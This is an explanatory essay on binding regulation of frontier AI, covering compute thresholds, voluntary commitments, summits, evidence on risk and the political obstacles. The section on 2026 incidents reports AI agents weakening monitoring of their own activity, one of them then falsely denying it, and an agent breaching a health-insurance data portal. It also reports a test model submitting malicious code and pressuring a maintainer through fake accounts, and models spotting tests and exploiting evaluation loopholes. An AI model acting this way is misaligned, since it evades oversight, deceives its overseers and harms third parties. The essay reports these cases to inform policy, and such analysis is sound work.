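# Regulatory guardrails for frontier AI: what a risk-based regime would require, and the political obstacles to it

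## What would a binding guardrail on frontier AI be?

A binding guardrail on frontier AI would be a legal duty or limit on developers that an authority can enforce with penalties or orders. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A handful of companies build nearly all of them. Much of what these companies do about severe risks is still voluntary. They test their models for dangerous abilities, publish some of the results and decide for themselves whether to go ahead. A binding guardrail would take away part of that choice. Since 2023, governments, scientists and the companies have argued over whether the law should limit this work, and how.

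### How companies build and release a frontier model

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from writing computer code to summarising a contract. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached, so a model that qualified in 2023 is well behind the frontier now. Legislators need something easier to measure than capability, and they have usually picked the amount of computation used in training. This is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation. A training threshold refers to the total number of operations in the whole run, not the speed of the chips.

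*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how a model is developed in stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that fix the strength of each connection in the network) whenever it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge but unpolished behaviour. Post-training refines it using further examples to imitate, rewards for good answers and penalties for bad ones. Finally, the developer turns the model into a product by adding parts such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests.

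A rule that takes effect at public release does not cover a model while a company is using it only internally. The company may use a new model for its own research and programming before any customer sees it, and may never sell it at all. If it does release the model, it can keep the weights on its own computers and let people use the model through a website or programming interface, which allows it to change or withdraw the model later. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, but an order to withdraw the model would then achieve little, because the company cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

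Few organisations can afford to develop a frontier model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, for chips, data and scarce specialists. One cheaper way to get a good model is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned one of its models this way for about $10,000, though that figure excludes pre-training and the cost of developing the stronger model. Regulators therefore have few companies to watch, which makes their job easier, but those companies are rich, well informed and hard to replace.

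### Assessment, commitment and rule

In public debate, "AI safety measures" refers to three different things, only one of which is a guardrail in the sense used here.

A scientific assessment describes what could go wrong, how likely it is and how good the evidence is. The best-known example is the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations and doesn't require companies to do anything.

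A voluntary commitment is a company's promise. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. CBS News also used the phrase "morally binding" in its headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The phrase is accurate, because a company that broke the commitment would be embarrassed and might displease the president, but would not have broken any law.

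A binding guardrail gives an authority the power to make developers comply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (S.B. 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a written policy on how the company assesses severe risks, what it does about them and when it holds a model back. The state's attorney general can seek court penalties against a developer that does not publish one.

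The same content can pass through all three forms. For example, researchers find that a test detects a dangerous ability, companies promise to run the test, and a legislature makes it compulsory. The last step also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable and who pays to reduce it, which the science cannot settle. Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" over when to act. If they act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed.

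Voluntary promises have some value. In 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, most of them under no legal duty to do so, and a company can revise a promise faster than a parliament can amend a statute. Promises have also served as models for laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the US state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did. But promises are weak when keeping them becomes inconvenient. Four leading developers agreed in November 2023 to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary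 safety commitments* (2024). This is one early case, reported second-hand, but the institute had no legal power to insist on access.

### Rules that rise with the risk

Most proposals for binding rules are "risk-based", meaning that the duties grow stricter as the danger from a model or developer grows. The United States regulates medical devices this way. A company can sell bandages under little more than basic quality controls, but the maker of a new pacemaker must first satisfy the regulator with clinical evidence. A uniform rule would either require needless trials for bandages or let pacemakers be sold without enough testing, and an outright ban would keep pacemakers from the people who need them. Under a risk-based regime for AI, a start-up with a small model would have few or no duties, while a frontier developer would have extensive ones. The analogy is imperfect because nobody knows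 as much about how frontier models fail as doctors know about how pacemakers do.

The danger that legislators have in mind is mostly of an extreme kind. Recent US laws and bills typically define a catastrophic risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or 1 billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. To reduce such risks a legislature can choose among these instruments, or combine them:

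- Disclosure: the developer must publish its safety framework, test results or other facts about a model, or hand them to an authority.
- Safety standards: the developer must meet stated requirements, for example on protecting model weights from theft.
- Outside audits: an independent body checks the developer's safety measures and its claims about them.
- Incident reporting: the developer must notify an authority of serious failures within a set time.
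- Pre-deployment approval, or licensing: the developer may not release a model until an authority permits it.
- Emergency orders: the government can suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.
- Liability: the developer must pay for harm that its model causes.

Disclosure rules, licensing and liability differ greatly in how much control they take from the developer. Under a pure disclosure rule, a developer may release a model with alarming test results, provided that it publishes them. Under licensing, the state decides whether the model may be released. Under liability, the developer is free to act but must pay afterwards for harm it is liable for, which is of limited use if the harm exceeds the company's assets.

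The same instrument can be voluntary or binding. Independent audits are voluntary under the White House commitment of September 2026, but CSIS classes them as a hard obligation under Illinois's S.B. 315. Even licensing, the most intrusive instrument for a developer in ordinary times, has had support from inside the industry. OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS.

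### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Official concern about frontier AI peaked in 2023. On 1 and 2 November, the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with certain narrow systems that could do comparable harm. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which led to the *International AI Safety Report*, and to develop "risk-based policies", while recognising that national approaches might differ. The declaration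 did not impose duties on companies or set deadlines for governments.

President Joe Biden had gone further at home two days before the summit opened. His executive order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training activities, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

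The order assigned more than 100 specific actions to over 50 federal entities, according to Harris and Jaikaran (2024) in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*. But its reporting duty was narrow, and a company that reported alarming test results could still release the model. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as one of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A further order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. Presidents both created and ended the reporting duty by executive order, without a vote in Congress.

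Developers made their most detailed promise yet between those two signatures, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. There, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under the text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not.

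On paper this is as strict as most proposed laws, and stricter than some. The difference is that each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", judges whether a model has crossed them, and may change its approach if it explains the change in public. Some who welcomed the commitments saw them as a beginning. In the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, called them a foundation for domestic regulation.

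The summits then shifted away from safety. Paris hosted an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, and the United States declined to join its closing statement. New Delhi's "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026 drew 300,000 people, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) described it as closer to a trade show than a policy conference. Fortune (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The United States signed this summit's declaration, which referred to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, but its delegate, Michael Kratsios, repeated that Washington rejected global governance of AI. Brookings attributes the shift partly to countries that build no frontier models and fear missing the technology's benefits more than they fear its dangers. Over the same period, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States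 turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Safety partly returned to the political agenda in 2026. In April Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model that can reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered making developers prove such models safe before release, but according to CSIS, the June order only set up a voluntary scheme for early government access. On 22 September leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and for governments to consider a new international body to verify compliance. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. The Joint Commitment at the White House came a week after the call.

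### What "political will" means

A common explanation for this record is that governments lack the political will to regulate. Political will here means the willingness of people with legal authority to use it and accept the consequences. Those people are the legislators who can pass a law, the presidents and governors who can sign or veto it, and the officials who can enforce it. The consequences include hostile campaigns from wealthy companies, lost investment, an advantage for rival countries, and blame if a rule turns out to be foolish.

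Under this definition, a lack of will is only one possible reason for the absence of a law, and the other reasons look the same from outside. A government may not know which tests or limits would reduce the danger. It may lack the administrative capacity to apply them because it has no engineers or inspectors. Or its legislators may have studied a bill and concluded that it would do more harm than good, which is a disagreement about policy and not evidence that they lack courage.

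A government averse to regulation can still act against a developer when it sees national security at stake. On 12 June 2026, the same month it left pre-release testing voluntary, the US government used export controls to block non-US citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The directive was mandatory, but it governed who could use the models and set no general safety standard.

Does the evidence about frontier models justify binding rules, and what would a risk-based regime have to contain, nationally and internationally, to work? If a workable design exists, do governments fail to adopt it because they lack the political will, or because they still lack the knowledge and administrative capacity to carry it out?

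## Is the evidence strong enough to justify binding rules?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and colleagues released in February, is the broadest review of the evidence. It covers research published before December 2025, so it includes none of the incidents of 2026. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. Laws on frontier developers deal mainly with malicious use and malfunctions, where the evidence ranges from documented crimes to laboratory studies and theory.

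### What the scientists found, and how sure they were

There is strong evidence that AI helps cyberattackers. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. An agent also finished in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity contest, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Underground marketplaces now sell ready-made AI tools to attackers with little skill. But Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, so the evidence does not yet show that computers will be less secure overall.

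The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is less direct. Models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Bengio and colleagues estimate that 23% of high-performing AI tools made specifically for biology have misuse potential. Nobody has shown that a model enabled a novice to build a working weapon, and it is still hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment would hinder someone who already had the instructions.

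Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, which developers have reduced but not enough for many high-stakes uses. Agents make this worse because a person has less time to step in before a mistake does damage. The most extreme malfunction is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The judgement in February was that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. The evidence on loss of control comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical argument.

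Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. Pre-release tests also do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. A reassuring test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it was a few years ago, though an alarming result is still evidence of risk.

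### Why the findings cannot settle the policy

Bengio and colleagues recommend no policy, and their contributors disagree about which policy is right. Sayash Kapoor and Stephen Casper, who both belonged to the writing group, accept much the same facts. But Kapoor has since argued against precautionary limits on AI companies, while Casper had already argued against waiting for proof.

Part of their disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof, which affects the outcome more when the evidence is weak. In the biological tests of 2025, developers could neither show nor rule out that their models would help a novice. If the law required developers to show that their models were safe, as it does for pacemakers, they would have to add safeguards before release, but if the government had to show that the models were dangerous, developers could release them as they are.

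The other part is about how much risk to accept. In purely monetary terms, a rule is worth its cost if *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the yearly probability of a disaster without the rule, *r* is the share of that probability the rule would remove, *H* is the harm and *C* is the rule's yearly cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs 50 million dollars a year and removes a fifth of the risk. It pays for itself if the yearly probability is above 25% for a disaster costing 1 billion dollars, or above 0.25% for one costing 100 billion. People who disagree about whether very large disasters are possible will therefore disagree about the rule, even if they agree about everything that has happened so far. Researchers can narrow the estimates of *p* and *r*, but they have no past AI catastrophes to count, and no experiment can establish how much a society should pay to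 avoid mass deaths.

Governments have to decide while the evidence is still uncertain, so they risk acting too early or too late. This "evidence dilemma" is hard to escape because capabilities change within months, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect and assess. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold important information. More research helps, but it does not remove the dilemma if the models have changed by the time the results arrive.

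### Waiting for better evidence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most developed case for government restraint. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy and to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They think drastic measures that assume a coming superintelligence would make matters worse.

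Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), applies this to misuse. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, and bypasses the normal democratic process. Such measures require a lot of effort and resources even when they work. Nuclear non-proliferation has needed an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though enriched uranium provides a physical bottleneck. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rivals can match a frontier model within months. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, first on releases, then on openly published weights and perhaps on the movement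 of researchers.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that governments have been wrong before. The United States once restricted the export of encryption software and proposed compulsory back doors in it, arguing that encryption would help criminals. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. Similarly, automated tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders use them routinely. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather fund more defences of this kind: security testing for hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report flaws, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against biological attacks whether or not AI played a part.

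This is a good argument against trying to contain AI indefinitely, but a weaker one against all precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and do not attach probabilities to the alternatives, while the case for precaution rests on outcomes much worse than the median. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this does not mean the technology will stay like its predecessors. It nevertheless accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because slowing down would also slow the development of defences. Resilience also needs time and competent government. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government has done little to build it, and that temporarily restricting access can give defenders a head start.

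Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) value evidence, but argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study before they materialise. Demanding more evidence can also serve the interests of those who demand it, as when tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation. The paper cites an article titled "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst" from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

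By the mid-1960s doctors had extensive data on smokers who had died, and the tobacco industry was disputing a harm that had already happened. No such record exists for catastrophic AI risk, which limits the historical comparison. The tobacco case is a reason to distrust the motives of some who ask for more evidence, but it is not much help in judging how dangerous frontier models are. The paper's practical proposal does not depend on the comparison. Casper and co-authors want the first rules to produce evidence, by making companies document, test and disclose what they do. If developers hold most of the relevant information and no law makes them share it, waiting will not improve the evidence much.

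LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, takes a similar position, which it calls "optionality". It argues that if transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, and nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, governments should build the capacity to respond to a wide range of outcomes rather than commit to one forecast.

The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan say that people on both sides support transparency requirements, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. The evidence seems strong enough to make such measures binding. They are a light burden compared with a ban, they would be useful even if the danger proved small, and they would help show whether it is. Rules that let a government stop a release need a stronger justification, which depends partly on how much risk a society will accept.

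### What a two-year delay would mean

The usual argument against delay is that models will keep improving in the meantime. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

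If a law takes two years from first draft to entry into force, and the length of task that models can manage keeps doubling every 3.6 months, that length would double about 6.7 times in the interim, a roughly 100-fold increase. A law drafted for models that can manage a 27-hour task would then first apply to models that can manage one of about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

The growth rate holds up fairly well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change either way would turn the hundredfold increase into a 67-fold or 170-fold one. The horizon of any single model is much less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses a model with an estimated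 horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Even so, a model that can complete tasks a hundred times longer is not necessarily a hundred times as capable, let alone as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that benchmarks can rank models but cannot establish how many times better one is than another.

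The tasks are also unusually favourable to AI. Developers can train models intensively on work that a computer can mark, such as programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in those two fields. Some of METR's newer tests call for judgement. In one, models had to design evaluations for METR's own use, and staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

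Estimates based on everyday work inside companies are lower too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizon with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, the hundredfold increase would still hold, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

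None of this means that progress is slow. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, and progress could speed up if AI accelerates AI research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark progress has been 1.9 times as fast since that month as before. METR thought that AI probably caused much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence.

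For a legislature, the calculation is better evidence about how to write a law than about when to pass one. A statute that names particular tests or dangerous abilities will probably be out of date soon after it takes effect, whether legislators pass it hastily in 2026 or wait until 2028. A government that starts early gains the most if it sets up an authority that can revise the details.

### The incidents of 2026

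Several events since the *International AI Safety Report* have added evidence from outside the laboratory, though none caused harm on a catastrophic scale. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, giving up sales, because it judged the model too good at finding software flaws to release to everyone at once. That decision is evidence of the model's capability, but a general release might not have caused a disaster, because defenders could have used the same model to find and repair the flaws. Anthropic held back without a law requiring it to, and nothing obliges its competitors to do the same with an equally capable model.

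By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, the company described two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own activity. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. These cases establish that agents sometimes get around safety controls in real use. How often this happens is unknown, because OpenAI chose what to publish and gave no total against which to compare the 19 cases. The cases also do not establish that any agent was pursuing a goal of its own.

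One of OpenAI's agents also broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, about three months later. This delay is the episode's strongest argument for regulation, because a reporting duty with a deadline would address it directly. Such a duty needs careful drafting. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* treats the breach and a May incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, as examples of what might go unreported even under European law.

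In July the UK AI Security Institute ran a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. The institute had left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result shows what could happen if someone stole the weights or removed the safeguards, but not how the model behaves for ordinary customers. Newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were being tested, so researchers cannot be certain whether the models have become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

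Taken with the February findings, these events make malfunction by agents a documented problem instead of a forecast. The gap between a minor data breach and a loss of control is still very large, and a person who thought the second impossible in January has no decisive reason to think otherwise now. (How far the incidents moved voters and legislators is a separate matter from what they prove.)

### Whether companies restrain themselves

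Binding rules would be less necessary if developers already kept the risks low voluntarily, but independent grades give little support for that. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, graded seven developers in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to manage extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The grades are more than a year old, and a campaigning group chose the criteria.

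Companies have since gone further than publishing policies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" and that the industry must slow down. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

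Others think the delay will make little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project and estimated that it postpones them by a median of only 2 to 3 days, probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. A rule that kept developers from using each new model for AI research for its first 60 to 90 days would do more, delaying full automation of that research by about two months. All these figures come from a speculative model with wide uncertainty. They also measure only time, but Amodei's stated aim was better security, and six weeks of security work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon.

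Amodei (2026) considers Anthropic's own restraint insufficient. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes legislation requiring risk assessments and outside testing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public, and a leader may gain from rules that hold everyone in place. Legislators therefore have reason to get advice elsewhere on how to write the rules, but this does not make Amodei's argument about incentives wrong, since Karpf shares it.

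The remaining option is for the companies to agree on limits among themselves. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers set evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to manipulate, and would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through rewards for good answers.

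Kaplan's objection fits Bengio and colleagues' finding that much recent progress came from post-training and from giving models more computing power while they work on an answer. A developer could make a model considerably more capable in these ways and still stay under a limit on text prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic would first have to find a better measure, and even then neither could force Google, Meta or a Chinese developer to follow the limit.

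## Which models and companies should the rules cover?

A risk-based law needs a test for whom it covers. The test can look at how much computation went into a model, what the model can do, or how big its developer is. California's S.B. 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year, using criteria included in AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025). Under these criteria, the test should ideally be simple, let developers work out before training whether the law will cover them, and let outsiders verify the answer. These criteria are sensible for any risk-based law, but the test should also pick out the dangerous models.

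### Training computation

A developer can estimate the computation needed to pre-train a language model before starting:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are mostly its weights, and tokens are the words or fragments of words it processes. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which makes about six in total. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26, operations. That is just above the 10^26 threshold in both S.B. 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, and 12 times the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act.

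*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gives the case for this kind of threshold. Among models of the same type, training computation is strongly correlated with capability, and it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. Large training runs are also so expensive that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Caputo (2025) added that regulators could prepare for a new model by roughly predicting its capability from the resources going into it. But he also saw growing evidence that progress through ever larger pre-training runs was ending, which would undermine rules that depend on it.

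A threshold based on training computation can miss capable models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make its o1 model, released in September 2024, reason before answering. The model does better when it has more time to reason. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. A training threshold also doesn't count the computation a model uses when it answers or the number of copies running, even though a developer can put hundreds of small models to work on one task.

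Both American texts do count reinforcement learning itself. Post-training once took about 1% of a model's training computation, but by mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10% to 20%. If a developer trained the trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, pre-training would take 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold. But if post-training made up 20% of the total, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would be covered. However, reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability with relatively little computation, so two models with the same total may differ greatly in what they can do.

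Distilled models, which learn from the outputs of stronger models, are harder to cover. Training one with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the EU's threshold and less than a fiftieth of the American one, even if the model it learned from was much stronger. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computation, but legislators later removed the reference to distillation. CSIS thinks they probably realised that developers might find other ways to make small, powerful models, which a rule about distillation would miss.

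Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that computation will stay easy to measure. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run from an earlier point, or let a model keep learning after release. Legislatures would have to decide whether the computation used in each case counts towards the total, and states could decide differently. Companies would have an incentive to choose whichever accounting method kept them below the threshold. These problems don't make a threshold unworkable, but they make CSET's claim about easy verification look optimistic.

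### How many models are over each line?

By CSIS's count, Epoch AI's data for May 2026 included three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. The American threshold of 10^26 would therefore cover three models, and the European threshold of 10^25 would cover about eighteen.

Those figures are probably too low. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list from about mid-2025, had 33 models above the European line and another 22 that the researchers could not confidently rule out. It also put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American line, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above it. Many developers do not publish how much computation they use, so Epoch AI often infers it from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor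 of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size could mean that GPT-4.5 is actually above the American line.

Developers know how much compute they use to train their models, so a law can require them to report it rather than leave regulators to estimate it. The EU requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model meets, or is expected to meet, the 10^25 threshold, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. An authority that suspected a company of failing to report would still have only rough outside estimates.

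Any fixed compute threshold will also cover more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The projection counts separate training runs, not every later version of a model. A threshold written for a handful of frontier models could come to cover hundreds, many of them well behind the frontier, unless somebody keeps raising it.

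### Measured capability

The AI Act uses training computation as a proxy for capability. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model belongs to the most strictly regulated category, models with "systemic risk", if suitable technical tools and benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities". A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. A provider can contest this presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

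The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A distilled model with dangerous abilities could therefore come under the strictest duties. The Commission can also change the threshold through secondary legislation. California's legislators considered a weaker provision for S.B. 53 but dropped it. The attorney general would have reported to them if smaller developers became dangerous, but covering those developers would have required a new law.

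Legislators care about what a model can do, so a law could in theory ignore computation and cover any model that reached a stated level of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan give several reasons against this. Experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and some of these properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. A developer could not know in advance whether the law would apply. A company that found a dangerous ability would also take on new duties, so it would have a reason not to look. This last objection seems to me the strongest, because the public still depends on developers for much of what it knows about their models.

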